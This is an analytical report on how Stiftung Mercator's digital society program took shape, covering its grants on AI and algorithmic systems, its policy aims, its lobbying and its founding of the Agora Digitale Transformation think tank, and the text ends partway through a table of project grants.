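# Stiftung Mercator's digital society program: strategy, priorities and how they changed

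## The foundation and its digital grants before 2021

Stiftung Mercator is a private, non-profit foundation in Essen, in the Ruhr region of western Germany. It funds think tanks, universities, associations and public bodies, mostly through multi-year grants. In 2020 it promised 64.2 million euros to 123 new projects. Since 2021 one of its four program areas, the Digital Society Centre ("Bereich Digitalisierte Gesellschaft"), has dealt with the effects of digital technology on democracy and public debate.

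Much of the Centre's work concerns algorithmic systems, meaning software that ranks, sorts, recommends or decides by computed rules. Examples include social network feeds and programs that score loan applicants. The term includes AI, and the foundation often uses it where others would say AI. Two EU laws matter throughout. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms, including risk assessment and data access for researchers. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The European Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020 and the AI Act in April 2021, after the foundation had made most of its early digital grants.

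### Ownership and money

The Schmidts, a trading family from Duisburg, founded Stiftung Mercator in 1996 and, according to one of its brochures, named it after the sixteenth-century cartographer Gerhard Mercator. It is a limited company with charitable status. Its shareholder is a second foundation, the Meridian Stiftung, which invests and manages the wealth the family has set aside for charitable purposes. Contributions from that endowment fund Stiftung Mercator. According to its 2020 annual report, it can therefore plan in the same way as a foundation funded entirely by its own investments.

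In 2020 Stiftung Mercator took in 59.2 million euros and spent 7.4 million on administration and 57.0 million on projects, including project staff. It had 101 employees at the end of that year. It handles most of its contacts with politicians, journalists and civil society through a project centre in Berlin, and it also kept liaison offices in Istanbul and Beijing.

The foundation reports its grants as approved sums, the totals it promises to projects at approval and usually pays out over several years. Approvals therefore differ from yearly spending. In 2018 the foundation approved 65.2 million euros and paid out 56.4 million, according to Stiftung Mercator's *Jahresbericht 2018*, its annual report. A project's final cost can also differ from the approved sum, and unspent money returns to the foundation for new grants, according to Stiftung Mercator's *Jahresbericht 2016*. Approved sums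 are therefore a much better guide to what the foundation wanted to do in a given year than to how much money a recipient had.

When the foundation sees a lasting gap in expertise that no existing institution can fill, it sets up a partner organisation, a separate body that it founds or co-owns and then funds for years. The best known are Agora Energiewende, a think tank on energy policy, and the Mercator Institute for China Studies. In 2020 the twelve partner organisations covered climate, China, Turkey, migration, language teaching, cultural education and the Ruhr region, but none focused on digital policy.

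### Four themes, none of them digital

Stiftung Mercator plans its work in multi-year strategies, and in its 2012 annual report it announced one called "Mercator 2020". From 2008 the foundation concentrated on integration, climate change and cultural education (broadly, the arts in schools), and in 2014 it added Europe. These four themes spanned its departments for science, education and international understanding. This arrangement lasted until the end of 2020, when the MERCATOR 2025 strategy replaced it.

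Before 2021, digital policy had no theme, department or budget of its own. Staff had to book digital projects under other headings, and their choices look rather haphazard. The same series of grants for digital media in schools appears under education in 2015, "further projects" in 2018 and cultural education in 2020. To work out how much the foundation spent on digital projects, one has to go through the lists of approvals line by line.

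### Was there a turn away from digital education?

The grant lists do not support the common account that the Digital Society Centre came out of a move from digital education to technology policy. That account sounds plausible because schools were among the foundation's largest concerns for years.

The series for schools began with a grant called "Individual support with digital media in schools". Stiftung Mercator's *Jahresbericht 2015* lists an approved sum of 160,000 euros for 2016 and 2017. Four other large German foundations took part: Bertelsmann Stiftung, Deutsche Telekom Stiftung, Robert Bosch Stiftung and Siemens Stiftung. The money was for public events and an online platform, where people from the education sector could discuss how digital media might help pupils learn at their own pace and work together. It did not pay for computers or teacher training. In the same year the foundation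 approved 8 million euros, fifty times as much, for a program to improve teaching in all-day schools.

This cooperation between foundations led to the Forum Bildung Digitalisierung ("forum for education and digitalisation"), which by 2018 was a registered association and received the grant money directly. The second phase of the grant, 380,000 euros for 2018 to 2021, was expressly for continuing the foundation's part in the Forum. The stated aim had become to use digital media in a way that was fair to all pupils and made pedagogical sense. In 2020 the foundation approved a third phase of 120,000 euros for 2021.

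The three phases add up to 660,000 euros. Because the foundation numbered them, it is unlikely that there was another main phase in 2017 or 2019. Support rose as technology policy grew, from an average of 80,000 euros per calendar year in the first phase to 95,000 in the second and 120,000 in the third. Stiftung Mercator was one member of a joint venture, and its contribution was modest and fairly steady.

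Little else went to digital education. In 2018 Stiftung Mercator gave the University of Bremen 50,000 euros to study how pupils use media for school. It also gave 25,000 euros to the Rat für Kulturelle Bildung, an expert council on arts education, for work on aesthetic learning at "digital cultural places". In 2020 it gave 60,000 euros toward the Dortmund world final of a robotics contest for young people. In 2016 it approved no grants for digital media in schools. The following table lists these sums alongside the grants for technology policy, AI and digital ethics in the same four years.

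| Year of approval | All approvals (million euros) | Digital education (euros) | Technology policy, AI and digital ethics (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 60 | 160,000 | 10,000 |
| 2016 | about 63 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2018 | 65.2 | 455,000 | 393,500 |
| 2020 | 64.2 | 180,000 | 3,283,860 |

Which projects count as digital is partly a matter of judgement. The table leaves out projects that used an online tool for another purpose, such as a learning platform for exchange students (360,000 euros) and a website with teaching material for newly arrived children (45,000 euros), both from 2016. Adding them would bring digital education to 1.2 million euros over the four years, still only about half a percent of everything the foundation approved in that period.

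So the foundation never had much digital education work to move away from. A weaker version of the account is true, though. The foundation was a major funder of schools in general, and when it chose its themes for the years from 2021, it dropped cultural education and added digital society. This was a change for the foundation as a whole, which had no earlier digital program.

### Technology policy arrives by way of foreign policy

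In 2018, Stiftung Mercator approved 160,000 euros for Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank on technology policy now called interface, to explore how foreign ministries and other foreign policy actors must adapt to use new technologies, and what risks these bring. The same think tank received 85,000 euros for the second phase of a project on resilient elections and democracy, so the two organisations had worked together before. A further 100,000 euros went to the Munich Security Conference for a side event on AI and foreign policy. Participants included Ludwig Siegele, whom the foundation was supporting as a Mercator Fellow in the planning staff of the German foreign ministry. The rest of the 2018 sum in the table went to a small project on "Twitter diplomacy".

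Three of these four grants concerned diplomacy and security, the fourth concerned elections, and none concerned schools. If the Digital Society Centre grew out of the older grants, it more likely grew out of the foundation's international work than its educational work, though 393,500 euros in grants is weak evidence for this.

In the preface to its annual report for 2020, Stiftung Mercator writes that it had begun to turn to the digital society before the pandemic made video calls and online lessons part of daily life. The grants it approved in 2018 support this, at least in showing that it was already interested in the subject. That year an independent commission under Wolfgang Marquardt also started to evaluate the foundation's work, and outside experts reviewed its priorities in 2019 and 2020.

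### The approvals of 2020

In 2020 the sums changed scale. Under the heading of science, Stiftung Mercator lists five grants on AI and digital ethics:

| Project | Recipient | Term | Approved sum (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion monitor on artificial intelligence | Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf | 2021–2024 | 1,140,000 |
| Ethics of Digitalisation | Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society | 2020–2022 | 970,000 |
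| European AI Fund | Network of European Foundations | 2020–2023 | 775,000 |
| Digital ethics in research programs | Center for Advanced Internet Studies | 2021–2024 | 300,000 |
| AI analysis unit on social questions | Stiftung Neue Verantwortung | 2020–2021 | 98,860 |

The five projects together received 3,283,860 euros. That is 5.1 percent of the 64.2 million euros approved in the year, and about 27 times the school grant of 120,000 euros. They also account for 83 percent of the science funding, which was just under 4 million euros for ten projects. Although science was still formally a general field of funding, in practice the foundation was using it for its digital projects until the new program could take them.

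The year 2020 is an awkward baseline for the period before the Digital Society Centre, because the foundation had already settled on its new direction and most of the money was for work in 2021 and later. The 2018 approvals, with around 0.6 percent for technology policy, are a fairer baseline.

The largest grant funded the opinion monitor. In the foundation's view, there was too little research on what people in Germany thought about AI and on how the public debate about it ran. The Düsseldorf researchers were to study both and report their findings to decision-makers. Unlike ordinary survey research, the project was meant to inform policymakers about public opinion while they wrote rules. The grant's term suited this purpose well, since the EU negotiated the AI Act between 2021 and 2024. The grant list records only the project's purpose, so it does not show whether the monitor changed any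 official's decision.

The subtitle of Ethics of Digitalisation, "From Principles to Practices", points to how much easier it is to agree that an algorithmic system should be fair or transparent than to work out what an engineer or a city official should then do differently. The Humboldt Institute in Berlin brought together practitioners and scholars from several disciplines and countries, and asked them for answers that people could apply. The Center for Advanced Internet Studies in Bochum received a smaller grant to bring ethical expertise into existing research programs on digital change, so that ethical questions would come up during the research.

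These three grants went to research institutions and account for 73 percent of the total. The remaining 873,860 euros went to organisations that mainly worked to influence policy or to fund others who do. The European AI Fund pools money from several foundations and makes its own grants. Its purpose was to help non-profit groups take an active part in European debates on the regulation and use of AI. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung received a little under 100,000 euros to analyse the social questions that AI raises. By value, the 2020 approvals were therefore mostly a turn to research about digital technology and its ethics, and it is slightly premature to call them a turn to technology policy.

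Two more of that year's digital grants are listed under integration. Das NETTZ, a networking centre for initiatives against hate speech online, received 260,000 euros. The University of Hildesheim received 880,000 euros, more than the European AI Fund, to develop and test an algorithmic procedure for distributing asylum seekers among municipalities, with researchers following the trial. Counting both grants would raise the digital share of the year's approvals to 6.9 percent. Of all these grants, only Hildesheim's paid for building an algorithmic system, which would influence where vulnerable people lived. That same year, the foundation first contributed to a fund for groups that wanted a voice in how Europe regulates such systems.

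## The program's aims and leadership from 2021 to 2025

The Digital Society Centre began work in 2021 under MERCATOR 2025, the foundation's strategy for 2021 to 2025. The strategy followed the outside review of 2019 and 2020. An international commission had also examined the foundation's strategy before it changed in 2014 (Stiftung Mercator, 2014). The 2014 change kept all the existing themes, while MERCATOR 2025 closed one and opened another.

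Stiftung Mercator closed its cultural education theme. The foundation considered this work a success, saying it had made cultural education part of the structures and quality standards of all the German states. In 2020, the last year of the old strategy, it still approved 5.8 million euros for eight projects in the field.

In the preface to the same annual report, the executive board lists the developments that called for a new strategy: weaker social cohesion, the worsening climate crisis, pressure on democracy and the rule of law, a partial retreat from multilateralism, tensions between China, Europe and the United States, and the pandemic. The board treats digital technology separately, as a change that runs through almost every area of society. It argues that this change does more than give society new tools, because algorithms increasingly determine what people see online, what price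 a website shows them and what opportunities they have.

The MERCATOR 2025 strategy made digital society one of four areas, alongside climate action, Europe in the World, and participation and cohesion. In the strategy's first year, the foundation as a whole approved 78 new projects worth about 51.2 million euros (Stiftung Mercator, 2022). It revised the strategy during its term but kept digital society as one of the four areas. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the advisory board encouraged the foundation to put more weight on the search for a new international order, according to Stiftung Mercator's annual report for that year.

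### The three aims

Stiftung Mercator's *Digital Society*, a short English statement of the program's strategy, lists three aims: to "support the adaptation of basic normative principles of social coexistence", to defend democracy against the negative consequences of the digital society, and to increase people's ability and willingness to take part in public discourse. It sets no target or date for any of them, and almost any project on technology and society would fit at least one. The Centre's 2022 description of itself narrows the aims a little.

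In 2022 the Centre said that it wanted to help renew society's normative foundations where algorithmic systems challenge them. This aim responds to a mismatch between existing rules and automated decisions. If a bank clerk refuses a loan, the applicant can ask why and complain to the clerk's superior, but if a program has scored the applicant, it may be unclear who made the decision and which characteristics counted. Ethical research, professional standards and proposals for new laws would serve the aim. An earlier grant, for the Ethics of Digitalisation project, already fitted it well. According to Leibniz-HBI, a media research institute in Hamburg, one of the project's questions was which criteria programmers should apply so that chatbots communicate without discriminating.

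Defending democracy is the most openly protective of the aims, though the strategy statement does not specify the harms. An obvious example would be a social network feed that spreads false election claims because they hold people's attention. In 2022 the Centre described its task here as analysing the effects of algorithmic systems on democracies. This is a sensible place to start, since a funder needs to know the size and causes of a harm to prevent it. The aim also requires legal and technical expertise that authorities can use when they supervise platforms.

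The aim about public debate concerns both people's ability to join in and their willingness to do so, which need different kinds of work. People may be unable to join in because they know too little about a subject or have no suitable place to discuss it, and better information or well-run citizens' forums can help with that. They may also be unwilling, for example because they expect abuse. By 2022 the Centre was speaking of better conditions for public engagement and participation, which puts less responsibility on individuals and more on platforms and institutions. The boundary between the digital program and the rest of the foundation was loose at this point. Das NETTZ, the networking centre for initiatives against online hate, came under participation and cohesion, although its work would have served the digital program's aim just as well.

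### Five demands to the Social Democrats

In 2022 the Centre submitted five demands to a policy convention of the Social Democratic Party (SPD), which then led the German government. The foundation describes its approach as non-party, and nothing in its *Fünf Forderungen für eine digitalisierte Gesellschaft* ("five demands for a digital society") is specific to the SPD. The Centre wrote that it wanted to support the work of its partners in civil society and research.

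The Centre starts from the view that questions about digitalisation are always also questions about how power is distributed. It therefore argues that politicians should treat digitalisation as a social process and insist on transparency and clear responsibilities. This makes the aim about norms more specific, because it implies that the rules most in need of adapting are those that determine who may use a system to make decisions about other people and who is accountable for the results.

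The Centre also wanted politicians to involve civil society early and to write this involvement into law. It argued that they had treated digitalisation for too long as a matter of innovation and economic policy. Non-profit groups speak for disadvantaged people and know how technology affects different parts of society, so they can point out problems that a ministry of economics might miss. Early involvement matters because a group that first sees a bill when it is nearly finished can change little beyond details. The demand is partly self-interested, since the foundation funds such groups and a legal right to consultation would make its grants more effective. The Centre may still be right about the missing expertise, but it did not say which groups should take part or who would choose them.

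The Centre also called for more knowledge about digitalisation and its effects to reach politicians and officials, above all from civil society and research. According to the Centre, a good deal of this knowledge already exists but stays within separate ministries, universities, non-profit groups and companies. This demand is closer to a method for all three aims than part of any one of them, and it suits a foundation that has long set up think tanks to advise governments.

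The Centre rejected "techno-solutionism", the belief that technology can solve complex social problems by itself. It preferred digitally supported public participation, in which people work out together what sort of future they want. This is the vaguest of the demands, and it is slightly at odds with the foundation's earlier grant to Hildesheim for an algorithm to distribute asylum seekers. The two are compatible if the algorithm is only one part of a wider reform, but the grant shows that the foundation as a whole was willing to pay for technical tools.

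The last demand, on algorithmic decisions, is by far the most concrete. The Centre wanted people to be able to question and study these systems critically, but considered this insufficient, because a published study of a faulty system does nothing for someone whom the system has already turned down. Citizens must therefore also be able to defend themselves against decisions, including wrong ones. The Centre divided the work between two parties:

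- Providers should create the conditions for a challenge, for example by keeping a human involved in the decision and by offering easy ways to contact them and seek redress.
- Legislators should define the legal framework and say clearly how authorities are to enforce it.

This would give the refused loan applicant a contact point, a person who can review the case, and a law to rely on if the bank provides neither. The human reviewer is the weak point, because someone who routinely confirms the computed result offers little protection, and the Centre did not specify what time, information or authority the reviewer should have.

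### Carla Hustedt's career and diagnosis

Carla Hustedt has directed the Centre since 2021. She probably had little part in writing the three aims, because Stiftung Mercator set its new course in 2020 and she worked for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, another large foundation, until April 2021. There she led the Ethics of Algorithms project. According to reframe[Tech]'s *Carla Hustedt*, she led the development of the Algo.Rules, nine rules for the ethical design of algorithmic systems, and coordinated the AI Ethics Impact Group, an interdisciplinary scientific alliance that developed an ethics label for AI. In 2019 she advised the German parliament's inquiry commission on AI about the transparency of algorithmic systems. She holds master's degrees in public administration from the London School of Economics and in public policy from the Hertie School.

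Design rules and labels work only if companies choose to adopt them or a law requires them to. Hustedt had also advised German and European policymakers on developing the AI Act, according to Rise of AI's *Carla Hustedt*, a conference biography. The 2022 demands combine both kinds of experience by placing duties on the designers of systems and calling for a law to back those duties.

In October 2022 Hustedt described one of the core problems as "a strong concentration of knowledge between a handful of private-sector players". In Table.Media's *Carla Hustedt* (2022), she called for more transparency, which she said would make fundamental rights easier to enforce, allow researchers and civil society to develop their own solutions, and make consumers more aware.

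That same month she made a different complaint, about the state, in Stiftung Mercator's *Stefan Heumann leitet künftig die neue Agora Digitale Transformation* (2022), a press release on the foundation's new digital policy think tank. She said that government confined itself too much to individual projects to limit damage, and that it should think ahead about how digitalisation could strengthen the economy and society, and move "from the back seat to the steering wheel". Over the previous year, her team had held about 100 conversations with people in politics, administration, civil society, research and business. They heard that knowledge did not reach the right places, that people overlooked connections between topics, and that Germany and Europe had no vision or overall strategy for digital change. This evidence is limited because the press release gives no breakdown of who said what, and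 many people who work on digital policy have an interest in governments listening to them more.

Hustedt describes the knowledge problem in two ways. In the interview, companies hold the knowledge and outsiders cannot get it. In the press release, as in the demand about knowledge transfer, the knowledge exists in many places but does not reach decision-makers. These accounts can both be true, because a platform company knows how its feed ranks posts, while researchers and non-profit groups may know more about what happens to its users. But the first problem often requires a law that compels companies to disclose what they know, while the second, in which ministries leave reports unread, requires intermediaries who can turn research into usable proposals.

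Hustedt still leads the program. *Executive Board*, Stiftung Mercator's staff page from 2026, lists her as director with four project managers, and the foundation gave her the same title when it announced a public discussion for August 2026. She therefore stayed on when Lars Grotewold succeeded Wolfgang Rohe as head of the foundation in January 2026, a change the foundation announced together with its updated strategy. She also chairs the steering committee of the European AI & Society Fund, formerly the European AI Fund.

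Her conference biographies give a rough idea of how the program grew. In 2024, re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society, credited her with more than 25 projects since 2021, on topics such as AI regulation, a healthy digital public sphere and public sector digitisation. Her later Rise of AI biography lists more than 50 projects and adds digital sovereignty, roughly Europe's ability to run essential technology without depending on foreign companies.

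### Requests to parliament by 2025

The newer topic also appears in the foundation's lobbying. Germany requires organisations that seek to influence parliament or the federal government to disclose this in a public register. In the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), the foundation reported spending between 190,001 and 200,000 euros on lobbying across all its themes in 2024, with the equivalent of three full-time staff. Three of the five specific matters it listed were digital.

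The foundation discussed with a member of parliament whether public administration needed an AI transparency register and what form it should take. This follows closely from the demand that people be able to examine algorithmic decisions, although the entry describes an exchange of views and no finished proposal. The foundation also wanted authorities to effectively enforce the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits the market power of the largest platforms. It wanted legislators to tighten the law, for example by extending it to cloud computing and generative AI, and raised the possibility of private lawsuits to strip companies of unlawful gains.

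In March 2025 the foundation sent members of parliament five pages of recommendations for the next government. The Lobbyregister's *Handlungsempfehlung für die nächste Bundesregierung* (2025) summarises them as calling on the government to plan digital innovation policy at the European level, prioritise investment in digital infrastructure, direct innovation toward social needs, and implement and enforce EU digital rules. Three years earlier the Centre had complained that politicians saw digitalisation mainly as a matter of innovation and economic policy, but the foundation was now making its own proposals for innovation policy. Its emphasis on enforcement reflects the changed legal situation, since the EU had by then adopted the DSA, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act.

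### Which AI risks the program names

Most of the AI risks in these texts concern systems already in use and the companies that own them. The 2022 demands deal with opaque decisions that people cannot contest. The demands, Hustedt's interview and the proposals on the Digital Markets Act all discuss concentrated power. In the foreword to the 2022 annual report, the executive board adds discrimination, privacy violations, fake information, propaganda and job losses, all in connection with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released at the end of that year. The board also writes that AI and algorithms play a central role in Russia's war against Ukraine, for example in spreading disinformation.

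The only reference to catastrophe is in the foreword, where the board mentions that certain scientists see the dangers as comparable to those of pandemics and nuclear war. This probably refers to a May 2023 statement published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, in which AI researchers and company leaders called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The board leaves out extinction and mentions the comparison at the end of a list of "possible horror scenarios". It then calls for a sense of proportion and for digital change guided by values, and names the new think tank, Agora Digitale Transformation, as one contribution. The think tank works on digital policy for the common good, which has little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

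The strategy statement, the five demands and the register entries do not cover AI that escapes human control or helps someone build a weapon. The foundation does not argue in them that these dangers are unreal. It more likely left them out because it had built the program around democracy and set its aims two years before ChatGPT appeared.

The emphasis was much the same in August 2026, when Hustedt was to moderate the public discussion on Europe's path in AI. The speakers included Philip Fox, co-author of the Europe 2031 scenario, which assumes a future led by the most advanced AI and proposes more investment, more computing power and, under certain conditions, partnerships with American providers. In its invitation, the foundation asked how Europe could thrive and "retain agency". Citing the scenario's critics, it listed the dangers as higher energy consumption, weaker protection for workers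 and the environment, and dependence on large technology companies for critical infrastructure.

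## How grants built policy expertise in Berlin and Brussels

From 2021, the Digital Society Centre paid for policy expertise in four ways. It founded a think tank, helped existing organisations operate and develop, worked through a fund shared by several foundations, and backed projects timed to particular laws or markets. Most of this work was aimed at the federal government and parliament in Berlin, the EU institutions in Brussels, or both.

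The Centre's total spending is hard to establish. According to Dr. Wassermann Audit GmbH's auditor's report (*Bestätigungsvermerk*) on the 2025 accounts, the foundation approved 61.3 million euros for 82 new projects that year, but the accounts do not break this down by program area. Totals also depend on how they are counted. For 2024, the accounts give 53.4 million euros and 122 projects, while Stiftung Mercator's annual report gives about 58.5 million, including follow-up commitments, and 108 projects. Individual grants are therefore more useful for understanding how the Centre worked than for estimating its budget.

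### Founding a think tank

Agora Digitale Transformation is by far the largest of the Centre's known investments. In 2022 Stiftung Mercator approved 8,631,252 euros for it from September 2022 to August 2027, or about 1.7 million euros a year. The grant made up roughly 15 percent of everything the foundation approved that year. The money pays for a standing team in Berlin that can work on digital policy between elections and have proposals ready when politicians need them.

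The foundation copied the model from Agora Energiewende and Agora Verkehrswende, its think tanks on energy and transport. Their analysts work closely with a council whose members come from politics, public administration, business, research and civil society, Stiftung Mercator explained when it announced the new Agora. Wolfgang Rohe, then head of the foundation, credited the older Agoras with identifying conflicts and possible compromises as well as solutions. The model appeals to lawmakers because likely opponents have had a chance to object before lawmakers receive a proposal. But such a council probably works best when its members share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. The climate Agoras could start from national emissions targets, whereas digital policy has no comparable number, so people first have to agree on a goal.

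Stefan Heumann became managing director of the Agora in January 2023. A political scientist, he had joined the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (now interface) in 2013, served on its board and sat on the German parliament's inquiry commission on AI. The foundation was already funding the think tank when he moved to the Agora. His appointment gave the Agora experience and contacts from the start, but in such a small field a new institution partly redistributes existing expertise. Heumann said people should judge the Agora by how well it turned research into concrete recommendations for politicians, which is a modest standard because a think tank can meet it even if nobody adopts the recommendations.

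By July 2026 the Agora was working on two subjects, the digital public sphere and digital government. Its entry in the Lobbyregister lists five papers that it sent to parliament and the federal government between 8 January and 14 March 2025, around the February election. They concerned how the next government should organise its digital work, including what a digital ministry or a minister of state for digital transformation should do. In its entries, the Agora reported lobbying costs of 60,001 to 70,000 euros for 2024 and 140,001 to 150,000 euros for 2025. The foundation reported 190,001 to 200,000 euros for 2025 in its own entry.

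### From a two-page paper to the coalition talks

One of the March papers allows an unusually close comparison between what the Agora asked for and what politicians wrote. In Agora Digitale Transformation's *Einheitliche digitale Infrastruktur für einen starken föderalen Staat* (2025), the think tank complained that German authorities ran more than 100 basic IT components, some of which did the same job. Such a component might be the login or payment function behind an online application. The duplication ties up money and staff and creates security risks. The Agora proposed a single shared platform and drafted a passage for the coalition agreement that negotiators could simply copy. It would have committed the government to:

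- shared basic components, open interfaces and nationwide standards, all of them binding;
- central funding of the platform by the federal government;
- joint control by FITKO, the body through which the federal government and the states cooperate on IT, and later also by a federal digital agency.

The Agora sent the paper on 14 March 2025. Eight days later, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats negotiating digital policy had a draft. In it, Koalitionsarbeitsgruppe 3 (2025) proposed a "Deutschland-Stack" that would combine AI, cloud services and basic components, with open interfaces and standards across all levels of government. This comes close to the technical part of the Agora's request. The negotiators were more cautious about the rest. They wanted to let states and municipalities use the platform without requiring them to, left the amounts in the cost table blank, and did not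 mention FITKO or a digital agency.

The resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The Agora said the state had already begun the platform approach, so the negotiators hardly needed its paper to think of it. The points on money and control would have been stronger evidence, but the negotiators' document doesn't include them. That document was also only a working draft, with rival wordings still in brackets.

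The same caution applies to the digital ministry, which the parties included in their coalition agreement, according to heise online's *Interview on the coalition agreement*. The Agora had made proposals for such a ministry, but so had much larger organisations. The industry association Bitkom registered its demand for a separate ministry on 4 December 2024, five weeks before the Agora sent its January paper, according to the Lobbyregister's *Schaffung eines eigenständigen Digitalministeriums* (2025). The ministry might well have come about without the Agora. Bitkom's *So viel Digitalisierung steckt im Koalitionsvertrag* (2025) welcomed the decision but complained that the agreement did not specify the ministry's powers. A small think tank probably has more chance of influencing such details than the decision itself.

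The new ministry soon began funding the Agora. For 2025 the Agora reported between 380,001 and 390,000 euros from it for E-Valuate, a research project on how federal ministries can direct their work toward measurable effects. Six teams carrying out parts of the government's digital strategy, including the AI initiative MISSION KI, tested the methods until the end of 2025. These tests are the best documented use of the Agora's work. The funding also means that the Agora lobbies a ministry that pays part of its costs.

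The Agora had less success with policy on online platforms. Before a summit on European digital sovereignty, it recommended that the government invest more in alternatives to the large technology companies, including the Fediverse, a set of connected social networks with no single owner. According to *Agora Digitale Transformation*, a topic page on the news site netzpolitik.org, the government treated sovereignty at the summit mainly as a race for leadership in innovation and wanted to weaken existing rules to that end, while civil society groups could only watch.

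### The Agora after August 2027

Heumann was still managing director on 1 July 2026. The foundation does not appear to have announced what will happen when its grant ends on 31 August 2027. The Agora would struggle without the grant. In 2025 it received between 1.08 and 1.09 million euros from the foundation, around 70 percent of the donations and public grants it declared. Dr. Wassermann Audit GmbH reported that the Agora still made a loss of 386,400 euros that year, which left it with equity of 121,100 euros. Several of the foundation's other companies also lost money in 2025, and the Agora may have been spending funds it had received earlier, so the loss is less alarming than it looks.

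Stiftung Mercator owns all of the Agora's shares and is its main funder. When the foundation announced the think tank, it described it as economically and politically independent. That may be true with regard to companies and parties, but the Agora is hardly independent of the foundation.

Agora Verkehrswende is a precedent for renewing the digital Agora's funding. In 2022 the foundation approved a third grant for Agora Verkehrswende, 7.5 million euros for 2024 to 2029. The approvals for 2024 and 2025 include no second grant under the digital Agora's name, so a renewal would have to come in 2026 or later. According to Stiftung Mercator, Lars Grotewold, now head of the foundation, co-founded both climate Agoras, so he may be sympathetic to the model.

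The foundation wants the institutions it sets up to eventually operate independently. At the end of 2024 it reported that two had done so, but in both cases established institutions took over the work. Three universities in the Ruhr continued a research centre after fifteen years of support, and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research took in a climate institute after twelve. Neither example shows that a policy think tank can replace the foundation's money with its own income, and the digital Agora will have had only five years of support.

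### Core funding for existing organisations

Core funding supports an organisation as a whole and can pay for management, fundraising and staff who keep following a law after a project on it has ended. The foundation's first support for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that examines automated decisions and campaigns for rules on them, lasted three years. It funded policy and advocacy work and was also supposed to help build a lasting organisation. AlgorithmWatch's *From evidence to impact* argued that digital rights groups had far less influence in Germany than their subject deserved. It compared them with the environmental movement, where WWF or Greenpeace alone probably had more money than all German political initiatives for digital rights combined.

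In 2025 Stiftung Mercator approved a further 1,650,000 euros for AlgorithmWatch for July 2026 to June 2030, or 412,500 a year, this time expressly as institutional funding. The project's title, "Von Wirkung zu Öffentlichkeit", means roughly "from impact to public attention". It fits AlgorithmWatch's earlier argument that digital rights groups can only secure stable finances if more people know about them. If that argument is right, the foundation is partly funding AlgorithmWatch to become less dependent on such grants.

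AlgorithmWatch tries to influence lawmakers in Berlin and Brussels. It drafts detailed proposals for German, European and international rules, and develops tests for whether an algorithmic system violates basic democratic principles. It also advises people affected by automated decisions on their legal options, which should improve its proposals by exposing the organisation to actual cases.

In justifying the second grant, the foundation calls AlgorithmWatch one of Europe's most important digital policy organisations, with an outstanding reputation among politicians and civil society. This is a funder's opinion of a group it has chosen to fund, and the justification cites no law or official decision that AlgorithmWatch changed. Such evidence is hard to produce with core funding. The grant supports everything an organisation does, including its successes and failures, so the funder cannot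 easily tell which work was worth paying for.

The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin is a research institute, further from day-to-day lawmaking. In October 2025, it announced 4 million euros in joint institutional funding from Stiftung Mercator, the Joachim Herz Stiftung and the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Demokratie, but did not say how much each foundation would contribute (HIIG, 2025). The institute also raises about 3 million euros a year for individual research projects.

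Until 2023 the institute's core funding came mainly from Google. Because the institute studies how states should regulate technology companies, it had an obvious reason to prefer other funders, whether or not Google ever influenced its findings. The new foundation money supports a change in its research themes, which now include democratic change and knowledge, the future of law, and innovation and entrepreneurship. In the announcement, Rohe praised the work on knowledge in democracy, while the head of the Joachim Herz Stiftung stressed entrepreneurship. The themes match the funders' interests closely enough to suggest that the funders had some say in them.

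The institute's influence on policy is mostly slow and indirect. It brings researchers together with politicians and officials at more than 60 events a year, and some of its more than 300 former staff and fellows now work in ministries. This approach suits broad questions, such as how AI changes the legal system, better than imminent votes. The risk is that nobody in government will use the research, even if it is good. The 2025 funding is too recent to have produced results.

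### Sharing a fund with other foundations

In 2020 Stiftung Mercator first contributed to the European AI & Society Fund, a pooled fund then called the European AI Fund. That grant ran until 2023 and went through the Network of European Foundations, which helps foundations run joint programs. It is unclear how much Stiftung Mercator has contributed since 2023.

A shared fund suits work on EU law because the European Parliament and the member states' governments negotiate that law together, so a group that knows only Berlin can reach only some of the people who decide. Without such a fund, a foundation in Essen would struggle to choose good groups in a dozen countries, and each group would have to apply separately to several foundations. With one, the foundations can choose groups together and each group can apply once. Because Carla Hustedt chairs the fund's steering committee, the Centre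 also has a say in how other foundations' money is spent.

In 2024 the foundation gave the Network of European Foundations another 250,000 euros for exchange between European and American experts on AI policy, from September 2024 to November 2025. The fund was probably involved, although it does not appear in the grant record. The project was meant to strengthen European civil society where AI regulation, competition control and industrial policy overlap. Few groups know all three fields well. A specialist in algorithmic discrimination, for example, may know little about who owns the data centres. American experts also had more experience with some of the companies concerned. Such a project immediately produces contacts and knowledge, and there is no public evidence that these changed a particular law.

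Pooled funds have two weaknesses. A foundation can rarely trace its own money to a result, because its contribution is mixed with everyone else's. And if several foundations leave their decisions to one committee, a group that the committee turns down may have few other places to apply, since the field already depends heavily on foundations.

### Projects timed to laws and markets

Project grants are generally smaller and more specific. They pay for a study, a method or a set of proposals that someone can use in an upcoming decision.

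| Recipient | Subject | Term | Approved sum (euros) | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| interface | Supervision under the DSA | Apr 2022–Mar 2024 | 150,000 | Berlin and Brussels |
| Finanzwende Recherche | Technology companies in finance | May 2024–Aug 2025 | 173,300 | Not specified |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | Election risks and data access | Aug 2024–Jan 2026 | 257,000 | EU law, German elections |
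| Rebalance Now | Competition policy | Jan 2025–Mar 2026 | 100,000 | Not specified |
| Democracy Reporting International | Online debate, DSA and AI Act | Jan 2026–Dec 2028 | 1,000,000 | Brussels |
| Finanzwende Recherche | Technology companies in finance, second phase | Jan 2026–Dec 2027 | 330,000 | Not specified |
| Purchasing association BME | Public technology purchasing | Feb 2026–Jan 2028 | 598,500 | Berlin |

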